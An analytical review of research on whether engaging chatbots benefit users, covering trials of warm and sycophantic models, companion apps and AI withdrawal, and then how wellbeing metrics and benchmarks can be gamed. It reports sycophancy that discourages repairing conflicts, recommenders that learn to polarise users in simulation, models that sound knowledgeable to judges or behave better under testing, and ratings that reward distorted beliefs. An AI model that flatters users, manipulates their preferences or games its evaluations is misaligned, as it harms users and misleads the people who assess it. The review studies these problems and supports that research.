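A company's A/B test can show which version of a chatbot people prefer. To find out whether that version is also better for them, researchers have to give similar groups of people chatbots that differ in appeal, and later measure something that matters outside the conversation. Few studies have done all of this. The trials that come closest lasted between five days and about a month, and most found no lasting difference in general wellbeing. The clearest signs of harm come from studies of flattery, and are in how people get on with one another.

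### Liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary how hard a chatbot tries to befriend its user, they trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. This one pushed them towards jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of personal experience and interest in the user's life. The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number λ. At λ = 1 the chatbot behaved like an eager friend, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 the model was unchanged.

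The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, a census-representative sample, to one of five versions of a chatbot. Participants talked to their version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The trial separates liking, which is the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can want to play more while enjoying it less.

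In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. Over the month, ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about 31 sessions, or a little over six weeks. Kirk and colleagues did not follow people for that long, so the lead might instead have levelled off at a few points. Raters in RLHF compare replies within a single conversation, so they would see only the original 11-point lead. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

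Signs of wanting did not fade in the same way. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and these ratings were 6 points higher for the warm versions. The sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those with a warm chatbot also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but this is weaker evidence about warmth because the average rate was similar for the warm and cold versions.

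After four weeks, emotional health, which combined scores for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was about the same in the warm and cold groups (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). People preferred the warm versions and felt slightly better straight after talking to them, but the trial found no clear benefit or harm at the end of the month. It was too small to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

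The topic of conversation made more difference. People who discussed personal matters liked the chatbot more at first, but ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to a chatbot just once. Only the political group had improved by comparison, which suggests that personal conversations did no direct harm but that people who had them missed a benefit. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

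Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen. About 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. If both trends were noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four possible groups, so that share is not alarming in itself. The difference between versions is more informative, as one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters. The pattern is still far short of a diagnosis, since a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in enjoyment are enough to produce it.

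Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. If that trend continued, ordinary development would bring models closer to λ = 0.5. Participants were paid to have short, scheduled conversations, so the trial can't show what happens when people talk to such a model for hours a night.

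### Advice that people follow

A chatbot might do more good by giving useful advice than by being good company. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this with 2,302 British adults, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed a hobby. The model's instructions varied across the first eight groups.

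Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, and its interval (−0.07 to 0.04) included zero. People who followed the advice had improved more than those who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group, so people ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

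This trial shows that discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more good than discussing a hobby with it. Anderson and colleagues cite it as evidence that assistants are not serving people well in personal matters, but the trial doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Everyone in it talked to GPT-4o, so it cannot show how people would have fared without a chatbot. It also compared topics and instructions, not a chatbot that people preferred with one they liked less. Finally, 20 minutes is a very small intervention, and even a conversation with a wise friend might not have changed the average of ten questionnaires three weeks later.

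Two features of the design limit how well the trial's results apply to ordinary use. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and a second model checked each reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that without this check, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

Experienced advisers expect more benefit from such advice than the trial found. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), raters such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches judged answers to 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. Without knowing the source of each answer, they ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they ranked by likely long-term benefit. The two studies are compatible, since advice can be better than a Reddit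 comment and still change little. But nobody followed up the people who wrote the posts, so the study did not test whether the raters' forecasts of long-term benefit were accurate. A developer who asked raters which answer will help more in the long run, instead of which they prefer, would be collecting the same kind of forecast. The raters also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

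### Flattery and other people

The difference between what people approve of and what benefits them is clearer when researchers vary how much a chatbot flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports two experiments in which people consulted an AI model about conflicts with someone else. Those who had a sycophantic model thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

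A company that ran this as an A/B test would release the sycophantic model, though some of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after a conversation, though, and these may not last. Someone who feels vindicated at first may still apologise a few days later. Some users are also in the right, and they may lose nothing by being less willing to make amends. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers largely to trust and the stated wish to return, which many companies would count as satisfaction.

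*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study of a census-representative American sample. By the end of the three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of response, most chose the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

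The fall in satisfaction may mean only that constant agreement from a chatbot had raised people's standards for their friends. Or people may have put less effort into those friendships, which would be a more lasting loss. Three weeks is too short to show whether either effect wears off.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a warm chatbot made no difference to social health over four weeks, because the trials varied different things. The steering vector made the model friendly and personal, while the chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study affirmed what users already believed. A friend can be affectionate and still tell someone that they owe an apology. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a person can have as many friends as before but enjoy their company less. If agreement causes the harm, a developer could keep much of the warmth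 that users like. This remains a guess because nobody has yet varied warmth and agreement separately in the same long trial.

### Chatbots that know the user

Users often want a chatbot to remember them, but there is little evidence on whether this benefits them. In the trial of personal advice, giving GPT-4o each person's details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice that wasn't personalised, though not above the level of the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues found that memory of earlier conversations affected neither liking nor health.

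*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focused on personalisation. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed, but personalisation affected what people disclosed and how open they were to advice. Consulting an AI could also change how willing people said they were to seek advice from other humans.

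The trial doesn't show whether anyone's life went better, because it mainly measured attitudes to the chatbot and to advice. Every group used a chatbot, so changes that all three shared could have other causes, such as getting used to the questions. Akbulut and colleagues also removed people who missed a session, who may have included those who found the conversations unpleasant. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they told it not to in the main study, an instruction that commercial products may not include.

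### What Claude's users rate highly

Experiments can establish causes, but their conversations are artificial. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real ones. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the facts or from their own values:

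- **Distorted beliefs.** The chatbot confirms something false or unfounded, such as a user's conviction that their colleagues are spying on them.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

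Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "does he love me" over dozens or hundreds of exchanges and accepted the chatbot's judgments of their partners.

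Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among conversations where the distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on distorted values or on the chatbot's directions, but still above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs.

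The low ratings do not prove that user approval eventually catches harm, because they follow partly from how the researchers picked the cases. The signs that identified the first group often included regret, such as a user writing that a message the chatbot had drafted "wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation can be expected to rate it badly. The high ratings for distorted beliefs are more informative. Someone who now believes that a conspiracy is real sees no mistake to complain about, and users can mark a conversation down only for harm they have recognised by the time they rate it.

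Sharma and colleagues give two caveats. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of a well-written letter and ignored the chatbot's verdict on their partner. There is also no record of how the same user would have rated a reply that declined to give a verdict. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers report that the pattern was consistent across topics, which counts against the explanation that personal conversations simply get higher ratings than failed attempts at coding. They also accept that some people want to defer to an adviser, which isn't always bad for them.

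The researchers also tested whether training would reproduce this preference. They used one of Anthropic's standard reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of chosen replies that were distorting. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means that optimising harder against this reward model would not remove the problem.

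### Companions and loneliness

The best evidence that people benefit from chatbots they enjoy comes from companion apps. In De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant.

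The relief didn't accumulate. De Freitas confirmed in Harvard's podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that people did not start the next day less lonely, and added that the loneliest people got the most relief. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis also left out anyone who missed a day, so it may overstate the benefit if people who disliked the chatbot dropped out.

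Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied on the same podcast that relief which is gone by morning suggests an addictive technology. But temporary relief need not be a sign of addiction, since a meal also relieves a hunger that returns the next day. On Kahneman's account, which averages all the moments of a life, an hour of relief each evening is a gain even if the mornings stay the same. Epstein's worry is stronger if the chatbot takes up time the person would have spent making friends, or if the company profits from preventing those friendships. De Freitas himself would like apps to encourage people to go out and talk to others.

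Longer trials with companions have been less encouraging. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on social health. But with two equal groups, a trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

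In another study described in the review, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier days. Even so, a peer can introduce someone to other people.

### Is heavy use a cause or a symptom?

People who use chatbots most tend to be worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The main correlation, as summarised in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), was that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and were more likely to use it in problematic ways. *Living with AI Companions* (2026),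 which surveyed people twice, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because those users spent less time with other people.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but the participants largely chose how much to chat. Heavy users could therefore end up lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that during a four-week study, 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up, become lonely and start chatting for 40 minutes a day, while the other 80 chat for ten. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove the correlation, because the break-ups came later. *Disrupted Companionship* cites evidence that something like this happens outside trials, since people with fewer offline friends are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company.

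*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness was lower in the 14-day group, with an estimated effect of −0.10 (p = 0.03), and −0.16 (p = 0.02) two weeks after people had started using AI again. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Companionship can't be the whole explanation, because 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead and spend some time talking with them.

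The result deserves some caution because participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and may have expected or tried to become more sociable. Neither p-value is far below 0.05. The benefit also lasted after people went back to AI, which is slightly odd unless they had formed new social habits. Loneliness is only one part of wellbeing, so the same people may have lost time at work or missed useful help. Still, this is better evidence that ordinary use can displace human contact than any correlation, and it concerns a product that people had chosen for themselves.

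None of these trials required people to use a chatbot for hours a day, and an ethics board would probably not allow one that did. Evidence about the heaviest users therefore comes from less reliable sources. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted or worried that they might be. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. These posts show that some people want to stop and find it hard, but not how many, or whether they would have been well without the chatbot.

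A comparison group matters for serious cases too. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6–8% of people in each group crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, within two to three weeks. The rate was similar whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby, so some chatbot users will probably get worse whatever they talk about.

The table sets each study's short-term signal beside what it found later or outside the conversation.

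| Study and duration | Short-term signal | Later outcome | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | People liked the warm versions more and felt better straight after using them | No difference in emotional or social health | No, the appeal brought no lasting benefit |
| Luettgau and colleagues, two to three weeks | Most people followed the advice | Wellbeing no higher than after talking about hobbies | No, though nobody went without a chatbot |
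| Cheng and colleagues, one session | Higher ratings, trust and wish to return for the sycophantic model | Less willingness to repair a conflict, measured straight afterwards | No, they moved in opposite directions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Most people chose the sycophantic style | Less satisfaction with human contact | No, they moved in opposite directions |
| Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Views of the chatbot changed more with repeated use than with personalisation | No general measure of wellbeing | Unknown |
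| De Freitas and colleagues, seven days | Less loneliness after each session | No lower starting point the next day | Only for a few hours |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Some people chose to use the chatbot more | Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less | No, but distress may have caused the use |
| Kraut and Yang, two weeks, then two more | Participants were already active users by choice | Less loneliness after they stopped | No, for loneliness |
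| Sharma and colleagues, single conversations | Above-average ratings where there was potential for distortion | Signs of regret after some actions, but continued belief in most cases of distorted belief | Only where users recognised the harm |

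## How can a measure of wellbeing be gamed or distorted?

After trials like these, a developer might optimise a wellbeing score instead of approval, such as users' average answer to a life-satisfaction question every three months. That score can go up without anyone's life improving. The system may change people's answers, unhappy users may stop answering, or the company may pick a measure that makes it look good. If the score comes from a benchmark, a model can learn the phrases that earn points. People can also start to care about the number itself.

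### Changing the answer instead of the life

The easiest way to raise a satisfaction rating is to cheer people up just before they give it. Suppose a compliment in the evening adds 0.3 points to the rating a user gives the next morning. Helping the same user repair a friendship also adds 0.3 points, but only after two months of awkward conversations. A system scored on a quarterly survey gets the same credit for either. If it can tell when surveys go out, it can learn to be charming the evening before each one and do little for users in between. A car salesman who tells buyers that anything below ten out of ten counts against him is also trying to influence the rating directly, but more openly.

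Lowering people's expectations has a more lasting effect. Suppose a user sees friends three times a month and thinks six would be normal. A chatbot could help them arrange three more evenings, which depends on when their friends are free, or persuade them that few adults manage more than three. Either would close the gap, and the user might sincerely report being more satisfied. Lowering expectations is sometimes good for people, since someone with a chronic illness may live better by expecting less of their body. But a higher satisfaction score doesn't show whether the chatbot helped someone in this way or talked a lonely person out of wanting company.

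Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions or preferences to earn more reward later. They use causal diagrams to show how this can arise. Designers intend the system to earn reward by recommending something the user already wants to click. But a recommendation can also change the user's interests in ways that make later clicks more likely, and a system that plans ahead may learn to exploit this. Their test compares the system's behaviour with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting user tampering.

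In user tampering, a system changes the person, while the function that scores the system works exactly as written. This differs from reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the function itself. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering work only if the system's observations contain no information about what the user really wants. Those fixes don't work for recommenders, which need to see how people respond in order to learn.

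Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated the problem. Their system recommended 30 political posts in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers built in this effect because studies of social media had found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

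With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. By the second half it had polarised these users, and it mainly showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise the centrist user, so it just showed them posts they liked.

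An invented example shows how sacrificing some clicks early can raise the total. Thirty left-wing posts with a 40% chance of a click get 12 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing posts first, at 10%, gets only 0.8 clicks, but if they raise the chance of a left-wing click to 70%, the remaining 22 posts get 15.4, for a total of 16.2. In the actual simulation, a much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, did about as well as the trained system. The system therefore didn't need to tamper to do well, but it learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

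*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a reward that is closer to a wellbeing score than clicks are. At each step, the reward was how much the simulated user valued the chosen item, given their preferences at that moment. This amounts to a satisfaction score with no measurement error. The users' preferences drifted towards what they expected the recommender to satisfy, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so serving them earned the system more reward.

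The table shows the total value of the recommendations when judged by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have developed from random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

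The long-horizon system best satisfied users' current preferences, but it did so by driving users towards the same tastes. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The random recommendations only crudely approximate how people's tastes would develop without a recommender.

The researchers trained the system in the last column on all three rows with equal weight, so its good results on the last two are unsurprising. The accompanying fall of about 30% in current satisfaction is more informative. The improvement also held when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices, which is all a real company would have.

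All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Neither study used a wellbeing questionnaire. Together, the studies show that a system can learn to change people in order to satisfy them, even if no developer intends it, but they don't show how often a real product would do so.

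### Who stops answering

A survey average can also rise because people who were harmed stop answering. Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to 1,000 users, and 750 gain 0.2 points of life satisfaction while 250 lose 1.0 point. The gains total 150 points and the losses 250, so the true average change is −0.10. If half of the harmed users stop answering and everyone else replies, the survey records 150 points of gains and 125 of losses among 875 people, an average of about +0.03. The measured average becomes positive once more than 100 of the 250 harmed users stop answering, even if every answer is honest.

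Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the new version causes people to drop out after the company has assigned them. Dropout can also make the new version look worse than it is. If half of the 750 who benefited had stopped using the chatbot because they had got what they needed, and all the harmed users had stayed, the survey would show −0.28.

The company would at least know that 125 people hadn't replied. If nobody's satisfaction can have changed by more than one point, the true average change is between −0.10 and +0.15, so the company can't rule out harm. This check is useful when an eighth of the answers are missing, but if only 2% of users reply, the possible range runs from almost −1 to almost +1.

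A developer who optimises this measure selects for the bias. Suppose a rival version reduces the harm to the 250 users from 1.0 to 0.6 points and loses none of them. Its average is zero, so it scores below the version that drove away 125 unhappy users. A developer who repeats such comparisons will tend to keep versions that unhappy users abandon. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on a general form of the problem, in which a learning system improves its results by changing the population it serves, for example by attracting a larger share of users who are easy to please. Krueger and colleagues studied this general form in small artificial problems.

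Missing answers are a familiar weakness of surveys, but it has so far only been argued, not shown, that developers end up selecting for them in real products. Retention is a better measure than a survey in this respect, because a harmed user who leaves lowers retention but is missing from the survey. But a harmed user who stays counts as a success.

### The company's choice of measure

People inside a company write the survey question, decide when to ask it and choose which results to publish. In the 1970s the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law, and school test scores were one of his examples. It puts more emphasis than Goodhart's law on people who stand to gain from a good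 number.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer similarly argue that if a government commits itself to maximising a national happiness index, officials gain a reason to manipulate the index or replace it with a more favourable one. Citizens also gain a reason to answer surveys strategically, because their answers now affect policy. Frey and Stutzer would rather see happiness research inform public debate than give governments a number to maximise. They argue from incentives rather than from documented cases of governments altering happiness figures. Their concern is still reasonable, since governments have manipulated other official statistics, such as Greece's deficit figures before the euro crisis.

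A company has more control over its measure of wellbeing than most governments do. National surveys usually come from a statistics office or an outside pollster, and opposition politicians and academics can examine them. A chatbot company designs the product, runs the survey and holds the answers. It has some reason to keep its internal figures accurate, because managers who believe an inflated number may not notice a problem until customers leave or sue, but that reason doesn't apply to figures it produces only for the public.

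The simplest way to choose a favourable measure is to rename an existing one. When YouTube moved to watch time in 2012, it said that more viewing meant happier viewers, and OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) cites the use of watch time for "user satisfaction" as an example of a proxy for something nobody can measure. Such substitutions can be sincere. YouTube's staff may have believed that satisfied people watch more, and they were probably right up to a point.

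A company could also count its precautions as results. Suppose a chatbot suggests a break after an hour, and the company reports the number of reminders as evidence of care. If users start to find the chatbot harder to stop using, and the share of sessions lasting an hour rises from 5% to 10%, the number of reminders will double and the company will appear to be taking more care.

Choosing among measures after seeing the results is harder for outsiders to spot. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures of wellbeing, none of which has really changed, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. In practice, wellbeing measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a company that publishes only its best result will still look better than it should.

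Strategic answering could also distort wellbeing surveys of chatbot users. Many people protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. If they had known that the model's future depended on a wellbeing survey, some would have had an incentive to exaggerate their wellbeing.

### Benchmarks that reward wording

A developer who can't wait months for users' answers may turn to a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the replies. Wellbeing benchmarks usually use other language models to score the replies. Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025) reports that the collective Building Humane Technology made a benchmark called HumaneBench, which covers eight principles. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes HumaneBench's 800 prompts, on subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress.

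The researchers tested 15 models under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to prioritise humane principles, and an instruction to disregard wellbeing. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies, and that the team also did some scoring by hand. Many models scored higher when told to be humane. But according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, 67% turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed prosocial. Two of those four were also judges, and the other two came from the same companies as those judges. This may be a coincidence, since Gemini was also a judge and no Google model is among the four.

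The result is a useful warning that an app developer could easily make a model harmful. It also shows that a one-sentence instruction can raise a model's score, whether or not users would be better off. The organisers of *Can AI Be Humane?*, an event on the results, take the models' poor scores for respecting users' attention as a sign that companies train them for engagement. That inference is weak, because the models could have learned the same habits from raters who simply prefer long, friendly replies.

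The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes with a fuller account of its scoring. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, test models with 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Each dimension has three component scores:

- **Objective.** The percentage of correct answers to factual questions, many of them from existing exams and benchmarks.
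- **Subjective.** The average mark for free-text replies to questions such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?"
- **Tangential.** The average mark for replies to questions from other dimensions, where a judge finds the reply relevant. If advice on retirement savings mentions talking to family, for example, the relationships judge marks it too.

For free-text replies, the judge takes the role of an expert and answers 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Each answer has a weight, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points. The total ranges from −103 to 32.5. The researchers raise negative totals to zero and rescale the rest to a maximum of 100. They then take the geometric mean of the three components to score each dimension, and of the seven dimensions to get the overall score. This prevents a strong dimension from fully making up for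 a weak one. The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.

The health scores show how much the judges depend on wording.

| Model | Objective health | Subjective health | Tangential health | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 | 76 | 54 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 23% on the factual questions, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Yet its free-text advice scored only four points below o3's. Hilliard and colleagues had a language model write the free-text questions from the same medical and nutrition material as the factual ones, so a judge that detected errors should have separated the two models by more, even though a model may not need much anatomy to give sensible advice about sleep or seeing a doctor. The combined score does separate them, because it includes the factual questions. If a developer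 trained only against the free-text judge, a model could learn to sound knowledgeable without being so.

A model can game the tangential score more subtly, because the average excludes replies that a judge finds irrelevant. Suppose a model mentions family in 20 replies about money. Ten score 90 and ten score 40, for an average of 65. If the model learns to leave family out of the ten weaker replies, the average rises to 90, even though the model now gives less advice about family.

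The overall score also depends on which dimensions the designers include. Hilliard and colleagues added faith to a framework developed at Harvard, whose author treats religious community as a route to flourishing, not a main component of it. o3 scored 43 for faith, and without that dimension its overall score would be about 78 instead of 72.

The judges see one reply to one question. If a user keeps asking at one in the morning whether their partner still loves them, a reply that acknowledges the worry, offers some comfort and suggests talking to the partner could score well. The model could give the same reply on ten nights and score just as well each time, because the judge of the tenth reply wouldn't know that the advice had already failed nine times. Training against such a benchmark would reward phrases like "that sounds really hard" and "is there someone you trust?" whether or not the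 user has anyone to call.

No published result shows that people who use the higher-scoring models end up better off. Hilliard and colleagues say that testing this would take a longitudinal study, and they leave even a comparison with human judges to future work. They cite research in which language-model judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. That finding may not apply to wellbeing. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets and found that their reliability varied substantially with the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges.

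MIT's ImpactBench has stronger checks. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that experts rate the benchmark's scenarios, simulated conversations and judges' verdicts, and that the researchers repeat the judging to see how much the verdicts vary. These checks can show that experts agree with a score, but not that the experts are right about what helps. In MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, the developers also invite companies to test models against the benchmark's criteria before release. This is a sensible use, but it gives companies a reason to train models to score well on the benchmark.

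A model might also behave better only when it detects a test. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* raises this possibility about another benchmark that uses language models as judges. There is no documented case of a company training a model to game a wellbeing benchmark. The closest experimental evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' work with simulated users, where extra safety training improved scores on public benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Thomas and Uminsky review a similar problem with essay-grading software, which gave good marks to sophisticated nonsense.

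### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a person with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, often a number that an institution supplies. For example, someone who wanted to be healthy ends up wanting to walk 10,000 steps a day.

Value capture differs from the other kinds of gaming, which make the score a worse measure of what the user cares about, because it changes what she cares about to fit the score. Suppose an assistant shows its user a weekly wellbeing score based on her mood. She notices that the score drops whenever she visits a dying aunt, so she visits less, and the score rises from 68 to 74. The score has measured her mood correctly throughout, and neither she nor the company has cheated.

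This makes it hard to say what the harm is. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, and she now wants a high score, she is better off with a score of 74. To call the change a loss, we have to appeal either to what she valued before or to an objective list of goods that includes being with a dying relative, whatever its effect on her mood. Appealing to her earlier values brings back the problem of deciding which version of a person should judge.

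Nguyen objects that the metric distorts people's values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that there is a problem but doubts that Nguyen's objection explains it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, but it can still help people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

In a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimising an incomplete objective eventually does great harm. Neth finds the theorem's main condition too weak to guarantee this, because harm follows only if the omitted goods can fall far enough. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

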